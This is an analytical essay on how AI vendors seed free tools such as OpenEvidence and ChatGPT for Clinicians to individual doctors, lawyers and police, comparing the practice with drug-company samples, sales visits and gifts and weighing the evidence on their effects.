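# Vendor seeding of individual professionals and the adoption of high-stakes AI tools

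## What vendor seeding is and how its effects can be judged

Vendor seeding means giving a product free or cheaply to chosen individuals so that their use spreads it and creates later demand. Consumer marketers have long done this. In 2006, for example, Philips gave power toothbrushes to 33,000 North Americans, along with rebates to pass on to other people (Libai, Muller and Peres, 2013). Legal publishers gave law students passwords to the research databases Lexis and Westlaw, and according to Above the Law's *Harvey Begins Law School Program To Get Students Hooked* (2025), new lawyers kept using whichever one they had learned on.

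AI companies now use the technique on people who do high-stakes work, where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, rights or livelihood. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, gives students and faculty free access at more than 40 law schools. Business Insider reported that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, sent free trials to individual police officers as well as to their departments. Much of the seeding in medicine involves clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions from the research literature, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians are both free for verified American doctors.

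### Selling to an institution, and going round it

Vendors ordinarily sell such software by persuading an institution, which is slow. At UCI Health, an academic medical centre in California, the vendor first completes a long questionnaire on data privacy, algorithm transparency and potential bias. IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers vet the answers. Proposals that pass this review go to a governance committee that includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers and lawyers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*.

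*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes an unusually careful purchase at McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas. McLeod wanted an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Four vendors recorded the same 15 scripted consultations, and 25 evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which company had produced them. The top two vendors then demonstrated their products to physicians while security staff examined the technology, and the selected product went through a 90-day pilot. Planning began in February 2024 and the full rollout in January 2025. Even after this testing, McLeod did not choose on the quality of the notes alone. It picked the runner-up, whose software offered more features and a more advanced design, over the company whose notes had ranked first.

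Public health systems can take longer. In July 2023 the English National Health Service (NHS) launched a £21 million fund to bring AI for reading chest scans to 66 hospital trusts. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied the rollout in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. The programme expected contracts by November 2023, but the three regional networks they studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts had the tools running. Much of the delay came from connecting the software to local systems, obtaining safety approvals, training staff to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI's, and similar work. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports that five NHS hospitals adopting a tool for spotting spinal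 fractures took 5 to 13 months to get from a signed contract to information-governance approval. Those that continued took another 7 to 12 months to reach the first patient scan.

Seeding changes who decides on a purchase, who pays, how long it takes and what gets checked. The individual professional decides instead of a committee. The employer pays nothing at first, because investors or advertisers cover the cost. Sign-up can take minutes. The vendor checks the customer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page explains that a doctor must supply a provider number and pass a licence check to open an account, but whether anyone checks the tool depends on the doctor.

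The missing institutional check would not be perfect. Some members of the NHS panels told Ramsay and colleagues that they were not confident they could tell competing AI products apart. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* article reports that 92% of organisations in a sample of only 25 health system executives evaluated outside AI tools before deployment, but some ran formal test cases and others only limited pilots.

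Seeding often leads to shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who pays for a chatbot subscription and uses it at work without telling the hospital is using shadow AI that no vendor seeded. A hospital may also know that a vendor has given its doctors a free tool and welcome it.

### From a free account to a contract

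Where seeding works as a vendor hopes, it passes through six stages.

1. Free access. The vendor opens the product to a professional without a charge and without the employer's signature.
2. First use. The professional tries it on a real problem, say an odd set of symptoms during a night shift.
3. Repeated use. The trial becomes a habit. Vendors can help it along with usage nudges: prompts, rewards or defaults that raise use of a tool without compelling it.
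4. Spread to colleagues. Other people see the tool in use, or hear about it, and open accounts of their own.
5. Reliance. The professional begins to act on the output and to arrange work around it.
6. Institutional purchase. The employer signs an agreement for a tool that its staff already use.

Some direct testimony supports the last link. Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026) reports that executives at Mount Sinai in New York found a third of the system's 9,000 doctors were already regular OpenEvidence users. The hospital later agreed to link the tool to its patient records. Its innovation chief explained in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature* that doctors "were asking for it". Familiarity also influenced the NHS purchases. Some trusts had existing relationships with suppliers and their clinicians preferred the product they knew, which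 Ramsay and colleagues give as a reason for scoring bids independently. "Purchase" may be too narrow a word for this stage, however, because in December 2026 OpenEvidence began offering American hospitals free integration with their record systems, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026).

Individual use does not always lead to a purchase. BuzzFeed News reported that a police crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried Clearview on a peer's recommendation and found that a detective in the department was already using it. The two ran 50 searches, and the department then decided not to buy. The steps toward adoption can also happen in a different order, since a doctor may come to rely on a tool before mentioning it to anyone.

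### A short primer on drug marketing

The closest well-studied relative of vendor seeding is the marketing of prescription drugs. The doctor chooses the drug, the patient takes it, and an insurer often pays much of the bill. *Pharmaceutical marketing* (Alagha and Fugh-Berman, 2022) quotes a phrase from the marketing literature, "The chooser is not the user." A company that wants to sell more of a drug therefore tries to persuade doctors to prescribe it.

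The drug industry's main instrument has been detailing, in which sales representatives visit individual prescribers to promote particular drugs. American drug companies spent more than $4.8 billion on detailing in 2000, out of more than $15.7 billion on all prescription drug promotion, according to *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007). Representatives bring information, meals and small gifts, but they don't take orders for drugs. They recruit respected physicians as paid speakers and learn what each doctor likes. They also know what each doctor prescribes, because data firms buy prescription records from pharmacies and sell them to drug companies, which rank physicians from one to ten by how much they prescribe.

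Representatives also leave free samples of branded drugs for prescribers to give to patients. A sample gives the representative a reason to call again and gets the doctor used to starting patients on that brand. The industry spent $13.5 billion on samples in the United States in 2016. Ahari is a former drug representative and Fugh-Berman is a physician who wants branded samples banned, so their account is much better evidence of what companies intend than of how much effect any one tactic has.

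Medicine has also developed ways to counter industry marketing. A formulary is a list of approved drugs that a committee chooses for an institution or insurer, so a representative can persuade a doctor and still lose sales because the drug is not on the list. Open Payments, a public US database created by the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, records payments and gifts from drug and device makers to clinicians. In academic detailing, independent educators use sales representatives' methods, such as visiting prescribers, to promote evidence-based care.

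### Fast, wide and careful are different things

Seeding could change how fast a tool spreads, how many people end up using it, and how critically they use it. Discussions of AI adoption tend not to distinguish these effects.

Libai and colleagues say that a seeding programme accelerates adoption when it brings forward a purchase the customer would have made anyway, and expands the market when it wins a customer who would otherwise have bought a rival brand or nothing. Suppose that, of 100 doctors, 15 would have taken up a tool within six months without seeding, and 60 within three years. If seeding gets all 60 to take it up within six months, a survey at that point will show 45 extra users, but a survey at three years will show none. Libai and colleagues, who simulated seeding on data from 12 real social networks, warn that firms measuring over a short period overestimate what the programme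 achieved. Because their definition of expansion includes customers taken from a competitor, a seeded tool can greatly expand its own market without increasing the number of doctors who use AI.

Physicians have taken up AI quickly. OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Electronic health records, by contrast, spread slowly until government regulation pushed their adoption. In the American Medical Association's survey, 81% of physicians used some form of AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, 2026). These figures don't show whether users check the tools' answers.

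Uncritical reliance means acting on a tool's output without the checking that its error rate and the stakes call for. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *c* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *H* the harm if nobody catches it, and *k* the burden of checking. For a doctor using the same tool, skipping the check may be sensible for the wording of a referral letter but reckless for a child's drug dose. Causes of uncritical reliance include lack of time and automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one could have noticed that it was wrong.

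Fast adoption of a good tool is therefore not harmful in itself. If the tool improves on what doctors did before, and they check it as much as they should, each month of delay deprives patients of some benefit. The slow NHS procurement may have protected patients from a poor product or kept a useful one from them. Ramsay and colleagues could not tell which, because the delays left them no time to study the effect on care.

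### What would show that seeding was the cause

Judging any of these outcomes means comparing it with what would have happened without the seeding. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have three common ways of estimating it.

A randomised trial uses chance to decide which people or institutions receive something, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. Alagha and Fugh-Berman describe a trial of 29 trainee doctors in which those with access to a cupboard of drug samples were less likely than the others to prescribe unadvertised drugs. The trial was too small to give more than an indication of the effect.

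A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change in an untreated control group from the change in a treated group. If use of a tool rises from 10% to 50% in seeded hospitals and from 10% to 30% in others, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. This assumes that use would have risen equally in both groups without seeding. In McLeod's pilot, time spent on notes fell by 28%, but Frost had no control group and concedes that seasonal variation may have contributed.

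A correlation shows only that two things occur together. Primary care doctors in Vermont who kept drug samples were less likely to prescribe the blood pressure drug that guidelines preferred. The samples may have influenced them, or doctors who already liked newer drugs may have been more willing to take samples. Drug companies make cause and effect harder to separate by targeting particular doctors. AI tools raise a similar problem, since the keenest professionals are likely to sign up first.

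A good trial of AI seeding would randomise whole hospitals, because use soon spreads from a doctor with a free account to colleagues. It would run for years, to show whether seeding increases total adoption or only brings it forward. It would also insert known errors into the tool's answers and count how many the users caught. Hospitals where doctors don't already use such tools are now hard to find, since more than half of American physicians regularly use OpenEvidence. A more practical study could use eligibility rules. At launch, OpenAI limited its free clinician product to the United States and to certain professions, so researchers could compare eligible and ineligible people before and after.

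### Drug marketing practices and their AI counterparts

| Drug marketing | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Free samples | Free accounts for verified professionals | A sample runs out and the patient then needs a prescription; an account can stay free for years |
| Detailing visits | Starter prompts and messages inside the tool | Software is present at the moment of decision, and a doctor cannot simply decline the appointment |
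| Meals and small gifts | Education credits and course certificates | The professional can earn the reward by using the product itself |
| Paid physician speakers | Colleagues who recommend the tool | A colleague can pass on a free tool at once, with no fee involved |
| Samples in training clinics | Free access for law students | Students may form the habit before any employer can assess the tool |
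| Purchased prescription records | The vendor's own usage logs | The vendor sees the questions as well as the decisions they lead to, and need not buy the data |
| Winning a place on a formulary | Winning approval from an AI governance committee | Insurers can refuse to pay for an unlisted drug; a free tool needs nobody's payment |

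## Free access: drug samples and free AI accounts

Vendor seeding starts with a free product, so fewer people have to approve its use. UpToDate, a clinical reference service from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, costs around $500 a seat, and hospitals usually buy the seats, according to *Free access bypasses hospital procurement*, a short note from the investment research firm Sacra. Seats for 1,000 doctors would cost about $500,000, and a hospital will want its procurement staff, lawyers and budget holders to review a purchase of that size. A doctor can start using OpenEvidence, which is free, without talking to any of them. Sacra adds that this works only because the basic product doesn't need patient records. Software that reads records usually has to pass a legal and security review, whatever it costs.

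A zero price also makes it sensible to try a tool that will probably disappoint. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a new tool will save her $1,000 worth of time over a year. The expected saving is $200, so she would not pay $500 to find out, but she might well spend ten minutes opening a free account. A free sign-up is therefore much weaker evidence of what she thinks of a tool than a purchase. Continued use is better evidence, because it keeps taking up her time.

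Once a doctor has a free AI account, that tool is the one at hand when a question comes up, much as drug samples are at hand in the cupboard of a clinic that accepts them. A sample saves the patient money, since the doctor doesn't pay for the drugs she prescribes, while a free AI account saves money for the doctor or her employer.

Free trials change what shoppers buy. Alagha and Fugh-Berman cite an analysis of six sets of sales data in which samples of new products raised sales in stores immediately and for another two to eight weeks, and other work in which the change in buying habits lasted up to 12 months. But those shoppers were choosing for themselves, so the research on drug samples is more direct evidence on whether a free product can move a trained professional away from her own judgement.

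### What samples do to prescribing

*Do drug samples influence resident prescribing behavior?* (Adair and Holmgren, 2005) reports the randomised trial mentioned earlier, of 29 trainee doctors at an inner-city primary care clinic. Half of the trainees, chosen at random, agreed not to use the clinic's free samples. The researchers had chosen five pairs of drug classes in advance, each matching heavily advertised drugs with cheaper or over-the-counter ones commonly used for the same conditions. Over six months they observed 390 decisions to start a drug. The trainees who could use samples chose the heavily advertised drugs more often and recommended over-the-counter drugs less often. The effect on cost was less clear. HealthDay's *Drug Makers' Free Samples May Bias Doctors* quotes Adair on "a trend toward less use of inexpensive drugs", and "trend" usually means a difference that could not be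 confidently separated from chance.

With only 14 or 15 doctors in each group, two or three with unusual habits could shift the result, and 390 decisions by the same few doctors provide less evidence than 390 decisions by different ones. The trainees also knew which group they were in. Those who had promised to do without samples may have thought harder about their prescribing just because they had made that promise, which would exaggerate the samples' effect. But both groups worked in the same clinic and could pick up each other's habits, which would hide part of a real effect.

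In a 2000 survey that Alagha and Fugh-Berman describe, Chew and colleagues presented 154 family and general physicians with three imaginary patients, one with a urinary tract infection, one with high blood pressure and one with depression, and listed the samples available for each. Among the physicians who chose to give a sample, between 49% and 95%, depending on the case, would have given a drug other than the one they preferred. These percentages exclude physicians who would not have used a sample, so the share of all physicians who would have given up their preferred drug was lower. The physicians said they mostly wanted to save the patient money. Younger physicians were more likely to use samples, and age was the only characteristic that independently predicted sample use.

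These were answers about imaginary patients, and doctors may behave differently with real ones. Doctors may also understate how much samples sway them, since few people like to admit it. In a 2018 survey of family medicine teaching clinics in Quebec, which also relied on self-reports, a similar share of health professionals (51%) said they gave patients a sample even when it was not their first choice.

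Other researchers compared doctors who had samples with doctors who did not. Symm and colleagues (2006) found that physicians at a family medicine clinic that allowed samples were much more likely to prescribe the sampled drugs than physicians at two similar clinics that did not. Because only one clinic allowed samples, something else about that clinic could explain the difference. Boltri and colleagues (2002) found that both trainees and their supervisors were less likely to prescribe a first-line drug for high blood pressure when samples of second-line drugs were available, which makes inexperience a less likely explanation. Hurley, Stafford and Lane (2014) studied prescriptions for acne and rosacea. Dermatologists use samples more than other specialists do, so an effect should be easier to detect in dermatology but may not generalise to other specialties.

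The wider literature generally supports the same conclusion, though not uniformly. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reviewed nine studies of free gifts, a category that included samples. Five studies linked gifts to more prescribing of the promoted drug, worse prescribing or higher cost. Three found a link for some kinds of gift but not others, and the ninth examined prescribers' beliefs about samples. The reviewers judged four of the nine to be at high risk of bias.

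In a pilot project, a managed care organisation found that physicians prescribed more generic drugs when generics filled the sample cupboard. A generic has no brand to promote, so at least part of the effect of samples seems to come from which drugs are within reach. If so, samples can push prescribing toward good choices as well as bad ones, depending on who fills the cupboard. Drug companies fill it with their most profitable products, which is a large part of why Alagha and Fugh-Berman argue for a ban on branded samples.

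They also argue that companies would not spend so much on samples if samples didn't sell drugs. That is a fair inference about sales, but it doesn't show that patients are harmed, which happens only if the sampled drug is worse, or costs more without being better. The evidence on guidelines is more relevant to that question. In the blood pressure studies, samples were associated with fewer prescriptions for the recommended drugs.

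### The case for samples

Clinicians like free drug samples partly because they find them useful for learning about new drugs. *Interactions between Non-Physician Clinicians and Industry*, a systematic review, reports that 73% of randomly selected American nurse practitioners in 2010 said samples were somewhat or very helpful for this purpose. *No More Free Drug Samples?* (Chimonas and Kassirer, 2009), which argues for ending the practice, also presents the industry's case for it. A spokesman for the industry's trade association said that samples help millions of patients who are short of money, foster appropriate use of medicines and acquaint physicians with new treatments.

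Free drug samples went largely to people who already had good access to care, which weakens the claim that they help poor patients. Fewer than a third of the Americans who received samples had low incomes, and people with the highest incomes were the most likely to get them. Among 200 asthma patients in Chicago, 4% of those on public aid had received samples, compared with 31% of those with insurance. The best predictor of receiving samples was the number of visits to the doctor.

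Marketers say that samples let a doctor find the drug that suits a particular patient before anyone spends money on it, an argument that also carries over to AI. Alagha and Fugh-Berman reply that no evidence shows samples help with diagnosis, but that doesn't quite answer the argument, because a doctor can be sure that a patient has high blood pressure and unsure which of four drugs will suit him. Still, a sample is a poor way to find out. If the patient's blood pressure falls on the sampled drug, the doctor learns that it works for him but not whether the cheaper drug in the guideline would have worked just as well, and she will probably never try the cheaper one.

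The best remaining argument for samples is that a patient who leaves the surgery with tablets can begin treatment that day, without going to a pharmacy or finding the money first. But skipping the pharmacy also means that no pharmacist checks for dangerous interactions, prints the instructions or creates a record. In the Quebec survey only 64% of clinicians noted in the patient's file that they had supplied a sample, so a recall might not reach everyone who had received one. Some patients also can't afford to keep buying the drug once the sample runs out. Several American hospitals keep the quick start and avoid these drawbacks by having doctors hand out vouchers, which the hospital pharmacy fills for free and records.

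Samples also tend to be new drugs, whose risks are the least well known. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and was the most widely distributed sample in the United States by 2002. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Chimonas and Kassirer add that four of the 15 drugs that doctors most often gave to children as samples in 2004 received new or stronger safety warnings within two years of approval. Free distribution got these drugs to more patients while doctors still knew little about them, though it did not itself cause the harms.

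### What the free AI accounts offer

OpenEvidence asks clinicians to register but not to pay. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, write that the service launched in 2023 to give health professionals free medical information, and it has stayed free as it has grown. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that when the company announced three new models in September 2026, it made them free to American clinicians.

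In December, the company began offering a free connection to hospital record systems. It comes with a business associate agreement, the contract that lets an outside company handle patient information for an American health provider. The company says that more than 60% of the questions from Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, now draw on a patient's chart. Seugling (2026) notes in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* that the announcement gives no data on accuracy or patient outcomes and does not explain how the company covers the cost of a free product.

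OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026. Physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists qualify, but registered nurses and medical students do not. The account includes OpenAI's strongest current models for health care, medical literature search with citations, help with letters and notes, and credits toward doctors' required continuing education. OpenAI describes the product as free "at launch", so it could charge later.

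The other terms suit a clinician acting alone. OpenAI does not train its models on what clinicians type into these accounts. Clinicians can sign a business associate agreement themselves in the settings menu, and must do so before entering identifiable patient information. According to the help page, they must also have the authority to sign, a condition that an employed doctor could easily overlook.

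Hospitals can buy ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Early adopters include Boston Children's Hospital and HCA Healthcare. The product adds central administration, agreements that cover many users and connections to the hospital's own data. The free version has no link to patient record systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Doctors can still do a great deal with the free account, and the features reserved for the hospital product are mostly ones an institution needs. Clinicians can open a free account even if their employer already uses the hospital product.

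### A million clinicians' questions

The best evidence on how clinicians use a free AI account comes from a study of OpenEvidence that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA on 15 October 2026. The study covered 952,008 verified American clinicians, who asked about 271 million questions from January 2024 to June 2026, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) recounts. Physicians made up 556,200 of the users and asked 63.5% of the questions. The rest came from nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and other health professionals.

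Between January 2024 and June 2026, the number of monthly users grew from 355 to more than 700,000, and the average number of questions each asked per month rose from 18 to 39.5. That implies an increase in total monthly questions from about 6,400 to nearly 28 million. About 90% of users returned from one month to the next, and roughly three-quarters of all users in the study were active in June 2026.

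Physicians averaged 37.1 questions in each month that they used the platform, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) compares each physician group's share of use with its share of the workforce, so a ratio of 1 means a group used the platform in proportion to its size. Physicians within ten years of graduating had a ratio of 2.54, and those still in specialist training had a ratio of 1.84. Among the specialties, the ratios were 2.00 for oncology and haematology, 1.88 for internal medicine, 1.80 for family medicine, 0.24 for radiology and orthopaedics, and 0.23 for ophthalmology.

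The researchers then had a language model sort 38.8 million questions by purpose. Just over half of the physicians' questions concerned clinical decisions. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that treatment and the management of a patient's condition accounted for 33.1%, diagnosis for 13.9% and drug information for 14.1%. Doctors therefore use the tool most for the kind of decision that drug companies have long tried to influence.

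Doctors often ask the tool about matters outside their own specialty. The share of such questions ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians, though the upper figure partly reflects the fact that emergency physicians see patients with every kind of illness. Doctors asking about another specialty have the most to gain from a good answer, but they are also the least likely to notice a bad one. By contrast, a cardiologist who receives free samples of a new statin can at least compare it with the statins she knows.

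Jena, a Harvard professor and the study's corresponding author, concluded that "an enormous number of physicians are using AI for clinical care", according to Harvard Medical School. The study supports that claim, but it did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the group of journals that includes JAMA signed a content agreement with the company in 2025, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. These ties give little reason to doubt a count of users, but they are a reason to want someone with no stake in the company to study accuracy and patient outcomes.

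Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross wrote an editorial to accompany the paper, and Jeannot (2026), in a French article also titled *OpenEvidence*, relays two of its cautions. The first is that a citation does not prove that the AI has read the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. The second is that nobody yet knows whether young doctors who get ready-made summaries learn more from them or skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

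### Did clinicians adopt the tool because it is good?

OpenEvidence attributes the growth to physicians finding its product useful. "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them," the company wrote in a July 2026 press release, which also stated that it had never paid, incentivised or compensated a physician for using the product (OpenEvidence, 2026). If this explanation is right, the comparison with drug samples is misleading, because people naturally use a free product that is useful.

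Some of the evidence favours this view. Oncologists used the tool more than eight times as much per person as ophthalmologists did. Price cannot explain this difference, because the tool was free to every specialty, but usefulness can. Oncologists choose among many drugs based on a fast-moving literature, while ophthalmologists spend more of their time on procedures. The 90% monthly return rate is further evidence, since busy doctors have little reason to go back to a tool that wastes their time, even if it is free.

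Doctors give similar reasons. In a poll by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 24% said that OpenEvidence saves time, while 13% called it too new or untested. One general practitioner said, "I will take an additional step to verify information if I am suspicious." That is sensible, but it protects patients only from errors that look suspicious.

OpenEvidence's other evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from a randomised study of 101 American physicians working through clinical cases, in which one group could consult any resource they liked. OpenEvidence emphasises that this group used its product in 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI chatbots together in 19.8%. At least 57.9% of the responses therefore involved no external chatbot, and the lead of 2.5 percentage points comes from only some of the 101 physicians. The physicians also came to the study with existing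 habits and accounts, so their choices reflect what had been free and within reach as well as what they thought was best.

Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes a contested study in which general-purpose AI models did better than OpenEvidence on benchmarks. If that finding holds up, something other than answer quality must account for part of OpenEvidence's lead, perhaps its agreements with medical journals, its citations or doctors' familiarity with it. Price is not an obvious explanation, since doctors could also use ordinary ChatGPT for free. OpenAI says that clinicians' use of ChatGPT more than doubled in the year before it launched the free clinician version, so demand was already growing before that offer existed.

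The statement about payment does not settle the matter either, because free access is an inducement even when the doctor receives no money. Drug companies do not pay doctors to accept samples, and samples still influence what they prescribe. OpenEvidence's release also claimed that physicians' daily use "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow". Less than five months later, the company offered to build its product into any American hospital's record system for free. A doctor who sees the tool inside every patient's chart will presumably use it more than one who has to open a separate app, even if the answers are the same.

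The growth curve can't show how much of a tool's adoption depended on its being free, because the price never varied. Two free tools could have identical curves, each reaching 70% of doctors, even if nearly all of the first tool's users would have paid $500 and only 25% of all doctors would have paid that much for the second. Giving away the first tool mostly cost the company revenue, while giving away the second brought in the other 45% of doctors, who made up most of its market. A steep rise doesn't settle the question either, because enthusiastic colleagues can spread a merely convenient tool as well as a good one.

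The two explanations are also compatible. Most of those extra users may find the second tool helpful but not worth $500. They would then have started using it because it was free and continued because it was good. We can therefore learn more about usefulness from the differences between specialties than from the total, and very little about price from the total.

A change in price or access would better show how much doctors value a free tool. According to Gesund.at, OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in the spring of 2026, so German and Austrian doctors lost a free tool for reasons that had little to do with how much they liked it. If many of them then paid for a similar service, that would be good evidence that they valued the tool for more than its price. If they went back to their old reference books without much complaint, the zero price was probably the bigger reason they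 had used it.

Heavy use by young doctors is just as hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues suggest that younger physicians are more comfortable with digital tools and that how doctors acquire knowledge is changing. Young doctors also have more to look up. But drug marketers aim samples at doctors early in their careers because those doctors are less certain what to prescribe, and the younger physicians in Chew's study were more willing to hand out samples. Whatever draws young doctors to a free tool, their habits are likely to be worth the most to its vendor because they have decades of practice ahead of them.

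### A sample runs out and an account does not

When a drug sample runs out and the patient needs a prescription, other people can affect whether the patient stays on the drug. An insurer may refuse to pay for it, a pharmacist may spot an interaction, or the patient may ask for something cheaper. The drug company wants the doctor to write the prescription but cannot avoid these checks. A free AI account has no equivalent point at which someone must decide whether its use should continue.

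A free AI account funded by advertising is more generous than drug samples in one respect, because nobody starts using it and then faces a bill she can't pay, as some patients do when their samples run out. The vendor's incentives are also different. Drug companies track how doctors use samples so that free tablets don't replace ones they could have sold. A company that earns its money from advertisers gains from each additional question that brings in more than it costs to answer.

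A free AI tool can also change after a doctor has come to trust it. Every tablet of a sampled drug contains the same compound, so what she learns from one patient still applies to the next supply. When OpenEvidence replaces its models, her experience with the old ones is a less certain guide to the new ones, even if those are better on average. The vendor also decides how long the free offer lasts, and European doctors have already seen one such offer end.

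## Sales visits, small gifts and the influence of colleagues

Professionals still have to hear about a free product, and drug companies employ sales representatives to tell them. The number of these representatives in the United States rose from 38,000 in 1995 to 100,000 in 2005, or about one for every 2.5 doctors the companies targeted, according to Fugh-Berman and Ahari. AI vendors can send messages through their software, but they also rely on people, including trainers, student ambassadors and users who tell their colleagues. Research on drug representatives gives some idea of how much this personal contact adds.

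### How a sales visit works

Drug sales representatives start by choosing which doctors to visit, using purchased prescription records that show which competing drugs each doctor favours and whether the doctor's prescribing changed after the last visit. Heavy prescribers get the most attention, but marketers also look for doctors who prescribe little and seem persuadable, whom one industry article called "hidden gems". Companies also court cardiologists, who write relatively few prescriptions, because family doctors keep renewing for years the prescriptions that specialists start.

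A drug representative's visit to a doctor usually lasts two to five minutes and covers one to three drugs, according to *Are Physicians "Easy Marks"?* (Mizik and Jacobson, 2004). With so little time, the representative depends on his relationship with the doctor. He notices a tennis racquet or a family photograph in the office, types the details into a database afterwards, and asks about the children by name next time. Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe how his approach varies with the doctor. He may ask a friendly doctor to prescribe his drugs as a favour. He brings journal articles to a sceptical one and flatters her by asking her to teach him. If a doctor refuses to see him, he buys lunch for her staff and hopes they will pass on his message.

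Most of the gifts are small, such as pens, notepads, coffee mugs and lunches, and are meant to make the doctor feel she owes something in return. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, argues that people repay gifts largely without deciding to. He gives the example of Hare Krishna members who handed flowers to travellers at an airport and then asked for a donation, which travellers often gave even when they didn't want the flower. In an experiment by Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, small gifts swayed recipients' decisions toward the giver even though the recipients knew this was the purpose. Neither example involves a doctor choosing a drug, but they make it plausible that a $15 lunch could influence a doctor who can easily afford her own.

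Sales representatives visit doctors repeatedly because the effect of each visit wears off. In Mizik and Jacobson's study, doctors received between 1.7 and 2 visits a month for each drug. According to Columbia Business School, researchers who followed the launch of a drug for postmenopausal women found that the effects of visits and samples could last up to 10 months.

### What visits and meals do to prescribing

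Doctors who have more contact with sales representatives generally prescribe more of the drugs those representatives promote. In *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*, Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues (2010) reviewed 58 studies, 29 of which looked at sales visits. None of the 29 found a decrease in prescribing of the promoted drug. Seventeen found only increases, six found an increase on some measures and no clear difference on others, five found no significant relationship, and one ran no statistical test.

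A later review, *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, considered visits, gifts and company-funded courses together. In 15 of its 19 studies, contact with companies was consistently associated with more prescribing of the promoted drug, lower-quality prescribing or higher costs. In a pooled analysis of the six studies with suitable data, exposed doctors had 2.52 times the odds of prescribing as the company wanted. For a doctor who would otherwise choose the promoted drug for 20% of suitable patients, that would mean choosing it for about 39%.

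That figure probably overstates the effect of the contact itself. Thirteen of the 19 studies compared doctors at a single point in time, and representatives visit busy practices more often. Those practices would write more prescriptions even without the visits. Changes over time can mislead too. In one study that Spurling and colleagues reviewed, prescribing of a drug fell as the companies cut their promotion to nothing, but most of both declines came after researchers had published evidence of problems with the drug. That evidence, rather than the cut in promotion, may explain much of the fall in prescribing.

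The best-known study of meals, *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016), has the same weakness. It matched Open Payments records to the Medicare prescriptions of 279,669 doctors and looked at four promoted brands. Meals made up 95% of the payments connected with these drugs and were worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal had higher odds of choosing the promoted drug over its rivals, by 18% for a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% for two blood pressure drugs, and 118% for an antidepressant. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs even more.

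The antidepressant accounted for only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so even odds 2.18 times as high would only take a doctor from prescribing it to 6 patients in 1,000 to prescribing it to about 13. A bigger problem is that the meals took place between August and December 2013, while the prescriptions covered the whole of that year, so some of the prescribing came before the meal that supposedly caused it. DeJong and colleagues call their finding an association, not a cause.

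Mizik and Jacobson came closer to isolating the effect of sales visits by comparing each doctor with herself over time. They had 24 months of data on 74,075 doctors and three drugs, supplied by a manufacturer on condition of anonymity. They tested whether a change in the number of visits a doctor received led to a change in her prescribing over that month and the next six. This method controls for anything about the doctor that stays constant, such as the size of her practice or a general liking for new drugs.

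For Drug A, which psychiatrists prescribed most, an extra visit directly produced 0.415 new prescriptions. Doctors also tend to repeat themselves, so each extra prescription led to another 0.734 later on. The total effect was therefore 0.415 / (1 − 0.734), or about 1.56 new prescriptions per visit. For Drug C, a visit directly produced 0.129 new prescriptions, and each of these led to only 0.156 more, for a total of 0.129 / (1 − 0.156), or about 0.15. A visit for Drug A directly produced about three times as many prescriptions as one for Drug C, but about ten times as many in total, because doctors formed a stronger habit of prescribing Drug A.

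The third drug, Drug B, fell in between at 0.32, so about three visits brought in one prescription. Mizik and Jacobson concluded that the effects were modest and that doctors are "tough sells". This fits a single visit, but doctors received visits constantly. If every visit had the same effect, the usual number of visits would account for about 20% of new prescriptions of Drug A, 7% of Drug B and 12% of Drug C. These shares are rough, since Spurling and colleagues found evidence that each further visit achieves less.

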